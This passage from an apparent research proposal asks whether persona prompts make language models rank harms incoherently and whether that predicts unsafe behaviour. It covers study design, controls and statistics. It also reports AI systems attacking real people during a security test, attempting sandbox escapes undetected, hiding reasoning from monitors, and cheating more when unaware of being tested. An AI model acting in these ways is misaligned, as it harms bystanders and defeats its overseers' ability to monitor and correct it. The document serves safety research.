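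The same noise would make the model refuse harmless requests. For a request one unit below the threshold, the rate of mistaken refusals also rises from 2% to 31%. Noise should therefore increase both kinds of error, whereas a change in caution reduces one and increases the other. In the ProMoral-Bench results, the role prompt made Gemini and DeepSeek answer far fewer harmful requests and refuse somewhat more harmless ones. That looks like a change in caution, although the increase in mistaken refusals wasn't significant across the four models together.

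Cycles could matter when an agent has to choose between harms in several steps, as in the money pump. Suppose it judges a death worse than a leak of medical records, the leak worse than a ten-minute delay, and the delay worse than the death. Starting with the leak, it could accept the delay as the lesser harm, and then accept the death as less harmful than the delay. None of the studies discussed here tested whether agents do this in practice.

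*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence from an intervention. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in an irrelevant addition, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or text meant to get around a refusal. One method trained the model to respond to the altered prompt as it had to the plain one, and the other trained its internal activations to match. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such additions. They reduced agreement with users' mistakes equally well, but the first was better at preserving refusals.

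Copying a small model's activations on the plain prompt into its processing of the altered prompt raised the rate at which it resisted the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%, without any training.

This experiment shows that making a model more consistent can make it safer, which a correlation alone couldn't show. But the failures were themselves inconsistencies, since the model refused the plain request and then complied with the altered one. Removing the inconsistency therefore removes the failure almost by definition. The results don't show that cycles among severity judgments cause harmful behaviour, or that training a model to rank harms consistently would make it refuse more reliably.

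The method also depends on the model responding well to the plain prompt, because a model that helped with the plain harmful request would learn to help with every version of it.

### The danger of a coherent but reversed ranking

One could argue that incoherence is a misleading warning sign, because a model that consistently ranks severe harms as minor and minor harms as severe is more dangerous than one with incoherent rankings. It reliably makes the wrong decision, while an incoherent model gets some decisions right by accident.

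The discussion of personas used five harms: a death, a broken leg, a leak of medical records, a stolen bicycle and a ten-minute delay. A hypothetical model refuses to help with the three it judges worst and helps with the other two. The table shows how many of the three actually worst harms it would help with.

| The model's judgments | Coherent? | Worst three harms it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | yes | 0 |
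| A new random order each time | no | 1.2 on average |
| Reversed ranking | yes | 2 |

Two of the three rankings are perfectly coherent, and they have the best and worst results. If the model instead had to choose the lesser of two harms, it would choose the greater one every time with the reversed ranking and half the time with the random one. An agent with coherent bad aims can also carry out a long plan to achieve them, while an agent that changes its mind at every step is likely to undo its own work.

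A defender of the argument from incoherence could reply that developers would immediately notice a reversed ranking, such as a model judging a delay worse than a death, but could miss occasional incoherence in a model that usually gives sensible answers. Most models give sensible answers about extreme cases, so incoherence may be the more realistic risk for them.

However, that reply doesn't help with the earlier example of a villain who ranks harms exactly as the assistant does but prefers to cause the worst ones, because no test of his severity judgments would reveal the danger.

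The link between coherence and safety depends on what the ranking is and how the model uses it. If a model's average judgments are decent and it tries to avoid what it judges worse, making its judgments less consistent should make it less safe, whereas the same change should make a model safer if its ranking is reversed, with worse harms ranked as milder. In a group containing both kinds of model, the two effects could cancel out, and coherence would appear unrelated to safety failures even though it affected safety in every model.

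## How to test the prediction

The study proposed here, which nobody has run, would test whether models whose rankings of harms become less coherent under role-play also have more safety failures. It would measure severity judgments and safety failures in the same models while they play the same characters, and account for simpler explanations such as weak refusal training or a cruel character.

### Choosing the harms

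The models would rank 20 harms, which make 190 pairs and 1,140 triads. Random answers would produce about 285 cycles, and the maximum is 330. A longer list would measure coherence more finely, but the number of questions grows with the square of the list's length.

Sixteen of the harms can come from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which includes 150 harmful and harmless requests to an AI system. In that study, 100 people in the United States each rated how harmful all 150 requests were, from 0 to 100. Researchers can therefore take any two requests and count how many people rated the first higher. They could call a pair agreed if at least 90 people ranked it the same way, and contested if the split was no wider than 60 to 40.

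Disagreement about harm partly reflects consistent differences between people, not just carelessness. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when it saw 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. A model that has learned from people with different values may waver over a contested pair because those people disagree about it. A cycle among requests that nearly everyone ranks the same way is a clearer sign of disorder, so the researchers should count such cycles separately.

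Li and colleagues focused on borderline cases, aiming to place 84% of the requests between 0.3 and 0.7 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. They found the most disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8. A random sample of 16 requests might therefore contain few agreed pairs, so the researchers would have to choose some requests from the ends of the scale.

Each of the other four requests repeats one of the sixteen and adds another harm. For example, if one request asks how to read a partner's private messages, its longer version also asks how to publish them. The longer request contains the shorter one, so a coherent judge should never call it less harmful. These four pairs give four comparisons with a right answer. They also give 72 checks of monotonicity, because the researchers can compare both requests in each pair with the other 18.

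PluriHarms is limited for this purpose because all its raters were in the United States and all its requests were in English. The raters also scored requests one at a time, so the collection doesn't show how often people's own comparisons form cycles. To measure that, the researchers would need a separate group of people to answer the 190 comparisons.

### Personas and questions

Each model would answer as its default persona and as three characters, one neutral, one benevolent and one malevolent. The neutral character has a name and a hobby but no particular morals. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours often made models, even the largest, worse at tasks. The researchers therefore need the neutral character to separate the effect of playing a villain from the effect of playing any character.

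The researchers would present every pair of requests in both orders and two wordings, asking which request is more harmful and which is less harmful, for a total of 760 questions per condition. They would test each assigned character in two conditions. In character, the model judges harm by the character's own standards. Out of character, the persona prompt stays in place, but the question tells the model to set the character aside and consider the people affected. With the default persona, this makes 5,320 questions per model, or 53,200 answers if the researchers ask each question ten times.

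If the model's ranking is disordered only when it answers in character, the model may be portraying someone with confused values. If the ranking is also disordered when it answers out of character, the persona prompt has probably affected the model's judgment more generally.

But the out-of-character ranking may be a poor predictor of how the model acts. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

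The researchers also have to check that the model is playing the malevolent character convincingly, since models portray villains less convincingly than decent people. Letting the model reason first may not help. In *Too Good to be Bad*, reasoning lowered the quality of the role-play for villains, egoists and even flawed but good characters. People who don't know which prompt the model received could rate how malevolent it seems from its replies to unrelated questions. The researchers would then use that rating in the analysis instead of the label on the prompt.

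### Scoring incoherence

The main score is the number of cycles in a persona's answers, averaged over orders and wordings, divided by 285. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random answers score about 1. Averaging can create a ranking that none of the separate versions has, so the researchers should also report the score for each version.

Some cycles will come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a persona has a perfect ranking but gives the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, at random. A triad becomes a cycle if the only wrong answer is the one comparing its worst and mildest requests, or if that is the only right answer. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1² × 0.9, or 9%, so the expected number of cycles in 1,140 triads is about 103.

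*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) shows how to estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. If each answer is wrong with probability e, asking about a pair in both orders gives conflicting answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so conflicts on 18% of pairs imply an error rate of 10%. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair, but models make most of them on close pairs, where they cause fewer cycles. At an 18% conflict rate, we should therefore probably expect fewer than 103 cycles in a single version of the questions. A much higher count would suggest that the persona has no single ranking.

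### A control for general confusion

A persona prompt might make a model worse at comparing anything. To detect this, the model would also rank 20 cities by population under each persona, with the same number of pairs, orders and wordings as in the harm comparisons.

Chawla and colleagues have used city populations in this way, with random labels for the options, and their results show why the control is necessary. OLMo 3 7B was less consistent about cities, where its answers required the equivalent of almost five rankings, than on the Moral Machine, where they required about 2.4. Someone who saw only the moral answers might have concluded that the model had conflicting values.

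The researchers could also ask the model for each city's population as a number. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses such estimates to check whether a model's comparisons agree with its own figures. If they don't, the model has trouble making comparisons even when it can state the figures. The researchers should choose cities that are about as hard for the default persona to compare as the harms are, since a list of very large and very small cities would produce few cycles under any persona.

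The malevolent character might also lie about the cities. If it reversed every answer, its ranking would still be transitive, so the researchers should record accuracy as well as cycles.

### Measuring safety failures

The safety test needs harms that are not in the ranking task. Otherwise a model might refuse a request only because it recognised the wording. The test could combine harmful requests with tasks in a simulated mailbox like the one Jaipersaud and Creager used. It should also include harmless requests, because noisy judgments ought to increase mistaken refusals as well as help with harmful requests.

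The sandbox should have no connection to the internet. AISI gave its agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has since tightened access and begun monitoring tests as they run. A simulated mailbox can use invented people and send nothing outside the sandbox.

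Whoever scores the failures shouldn't see the rankings. Hiding the persona from them is harder, because a model playing a villain usually writes like one. The scorers could therefore work mainly from a log of the model's actions, such as which files it sent and to whom.

Researchers should report harmful actions both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs in which the model reached a decision, because the two can differ greatly. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test in which models tried to escape a weakly protected sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs, and 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, or about 16% of all runs.

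Conversation length matters too. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona were at first more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation continued, their refusals of harmful requests moved back towards the level without a persona. A test of the prediction should therefore use short conversations, or measure the ranking and the failures after the same number of turns.

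### Missing answers and hidden reasoning

Some models refuse to judge some harmful requests. When Li and colleagues asked models to rate the PluriHarms requests, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%. Qwen3 8B never refused, but it gave a usable answer only 65.6% of the time. If a model skipped 14.9% of the comparisons at random, only about 703 of the 1,140 triads would be complete.

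A model probably refuses most often when both requests are very harmful, so refusals are unlikely to be random. Researchers should calculate the score from complete triads and report refusals separately, because counting a refusal as a 50% choice would make a cautious model look indifferent between the two requests. They could also calculate the score twice more, filling in the missing answers to produce first as few cycles as possible and then as many as possible, to see whether the conclusion changes.

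Written reasoning can't reliably show how a model reached its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, including the need to write down intermediate steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

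A model that answers a severity question with a single letter may have weighed the two requests at length, or recognised the question as a test, without writing anything about it. The study should run the questions with written reasoning on and off, but score only the answers and actions, because a clear explanation isn't evidence of a coherent ranking.

### Awareness of being tested

Models that notice a test may behave better than they would in use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more and got higher safety scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses Claude Mythos 5.2 as its main example. Anthropic's tools indicated that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this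 influence a substantive choice. But cheema objects that this figure doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding statements of awareness to open models' reasoning had little effect on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found, also in open models, that detecting a test was only weakly related to behaving differently in it.

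Test awareness could create a false link between coherence and safety, or hide a real one. A model that recognises tests might answer the severity questions carefully and also behave well in the sandbox. Coherence would then correlate with safety across models even if neither affected the other.

The researchers could measure part of the problem by running every sandbox task with and without a line saying that the environment is part of a benchmark, then checking whether the link between incoherence and failures is the same in both versions. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one such line to a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

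If the line makes no difference, the model may be ignoring the information, or it may already have guessed it. Asking the model afterwards can't fully settle which. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to keep its awareness of being evaluated out of its written reasoning, which shows that a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for that belief. The study should therefore count such cases as failures and report their number.

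### The regression

For each model and persona, the researchers would fit

log-odds of a safety failure ≈ a + b₁ × default refusal rate + b₂ × malevolence + b₃ × capability + b₄ × rank agreement + b₅ × control-task cycles + c₁ × incoherence + c₂ × incoherence × rank agreement

The default refusal rate is how often the model, without a persona, refuses a separate set of harmful requests. Capability is the model's score on a general benchmark. Rank agreement here compares the persona's answers on the agreed pairs with people's answers, rather than with the default persona's. It must be a separate predictor because a persona can reverse a ranking without creating any cycles.

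The last term allows disorder to make behaviour worse in a persona with an ordinary ranking and better in one with a reversed ranking. The formula can't separate these effects completely, because a badly scrambled ranking can't agree strongly with people's ranking or its reverse.

The researchers would then leave out all the models from one developer, fit the formula to the rest, and use it to predict the failures of the models they left out. They would repeat this for every developer, with and without the two incoherence terms. The prediction is correct only if those terms reduce the error on the left-out models. Leaving out one model at a time would be too easy a test, because models from the same developer often share training methods. With so many predictors and so few models, the researchers should choose the formula and the main score before collecting any data.

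### Reliability and the number of models

Errors of measurement make a correlation look smaller. A measure's reliability is how well two independent measurements of the same thing agree, from 0 to 1. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If incoherence and safety failures have a true correlation of 0.5, but the measures of them have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.42, or 0.32. The table shows how many independent models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

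| True correlation | Reliability of incoherence | Reliability of failures | Observed correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 206 |

Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 aren't especially pessimistic. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual standard for human tests and says that many measurements of language models fall well below it.

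Four personas of one model provide less information than four separate models, because a model that is cautious in one role tends to be cautious in others. If two personas of the same model typically correlate at 0.8 on both incoherence and failures, 100 observations from 25 models would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones. The study would then need about 54 models to match 73 independent observations. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so even 54 may be too few.

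The closest precedent is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which covered models from 17 developers. Contreras asked each model 300 questions about its own behaviour, 30 times, and had people rate samples of its writing. He counted each model's 30 runs as one observation. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was only 0.09. The ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, which would have limited the observed correlations to maximums between 0.55 and 0.78, so unreliable ratings can't explain most of the gap.

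Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar result in 17 models. Scores on standard tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match what the models did when writing reference letters, recommending neighbourhoods or giving advice, and the correlations for sexism and racism were sometimes negative. These tests were questionnaires about attitudes. Comparisons of specific harms may predict behaviour better, as they did for Qwen, but a true correlation of 0.5 is still an optimistic assumption.

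Repeating the same questions is a poor way to estimate reliability. In Contreras's study, repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, but the models' ranking on direct questions was unrelated to their ranking on short scenarios about the same tendencies. The researchers should therefore write a second list of 20 harms and check whether the same models are incoherent on both. A pilot study is also important because if nearly all models have only a handful of cycles, chance will determine which model has the most, and the reliability will be low.

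*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can correct an observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. With 73 independent models and an observed correlation of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.52. After the correction, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.80.

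### Results that would support each hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Rankings under role-play | Predicting failures in unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence weakens restraint | More cycles on agreed pairs, with little change on cities | The incoherence terms help |
| The persona has different values | Few cycles, but low or negative rank agreement | Rank agreement helps and incoherence adds nothing |
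| The persona prompt causes general confusion | More cycles on both harms and cities | Control-task cycles help and incoherence adds nothing |
| The model knows what is harmful but does it anyway | Out-of-character ranking stays intact | Malevolence helps and neither ranking measure adds anything |

If role-play produced no extra cycles in any persona, the argument's second premise would fail, regardless of the sandbox results. If it produced cycles only among contested requests, the model might be drawing on several reasonable views, and any link between cycles and failures would need a different explanation.

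Measuring how often each persona refuses harmless requests would help identify the cause. If the less coherent personas help with harmful requests more often but don't refuse harmless ones more often, they are probably just less cautious, and the cycles may be a side effect of the persona.

If the observed correlation were exactly zero in 73 independent models, the corrected confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35, which would rule out a true correlation of 0.5 but not one of 0.3. A developer might not mind missing a correlation that weak, since it would account for only 9% of the variation in failures.

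Even if the result is positive, some unmeasured feature of a model's training could produce both the incoherence and the failures. To test whether incoherence causes failures, researchers could train some copies of a model to rank harms consistently, give other copies the same amount of training on cities, and compare how often the two groups fail under the malevolent persona. The training examples would have to leave out refusals and harmful requests like those in the sandbox, because those could make the model safer directly.
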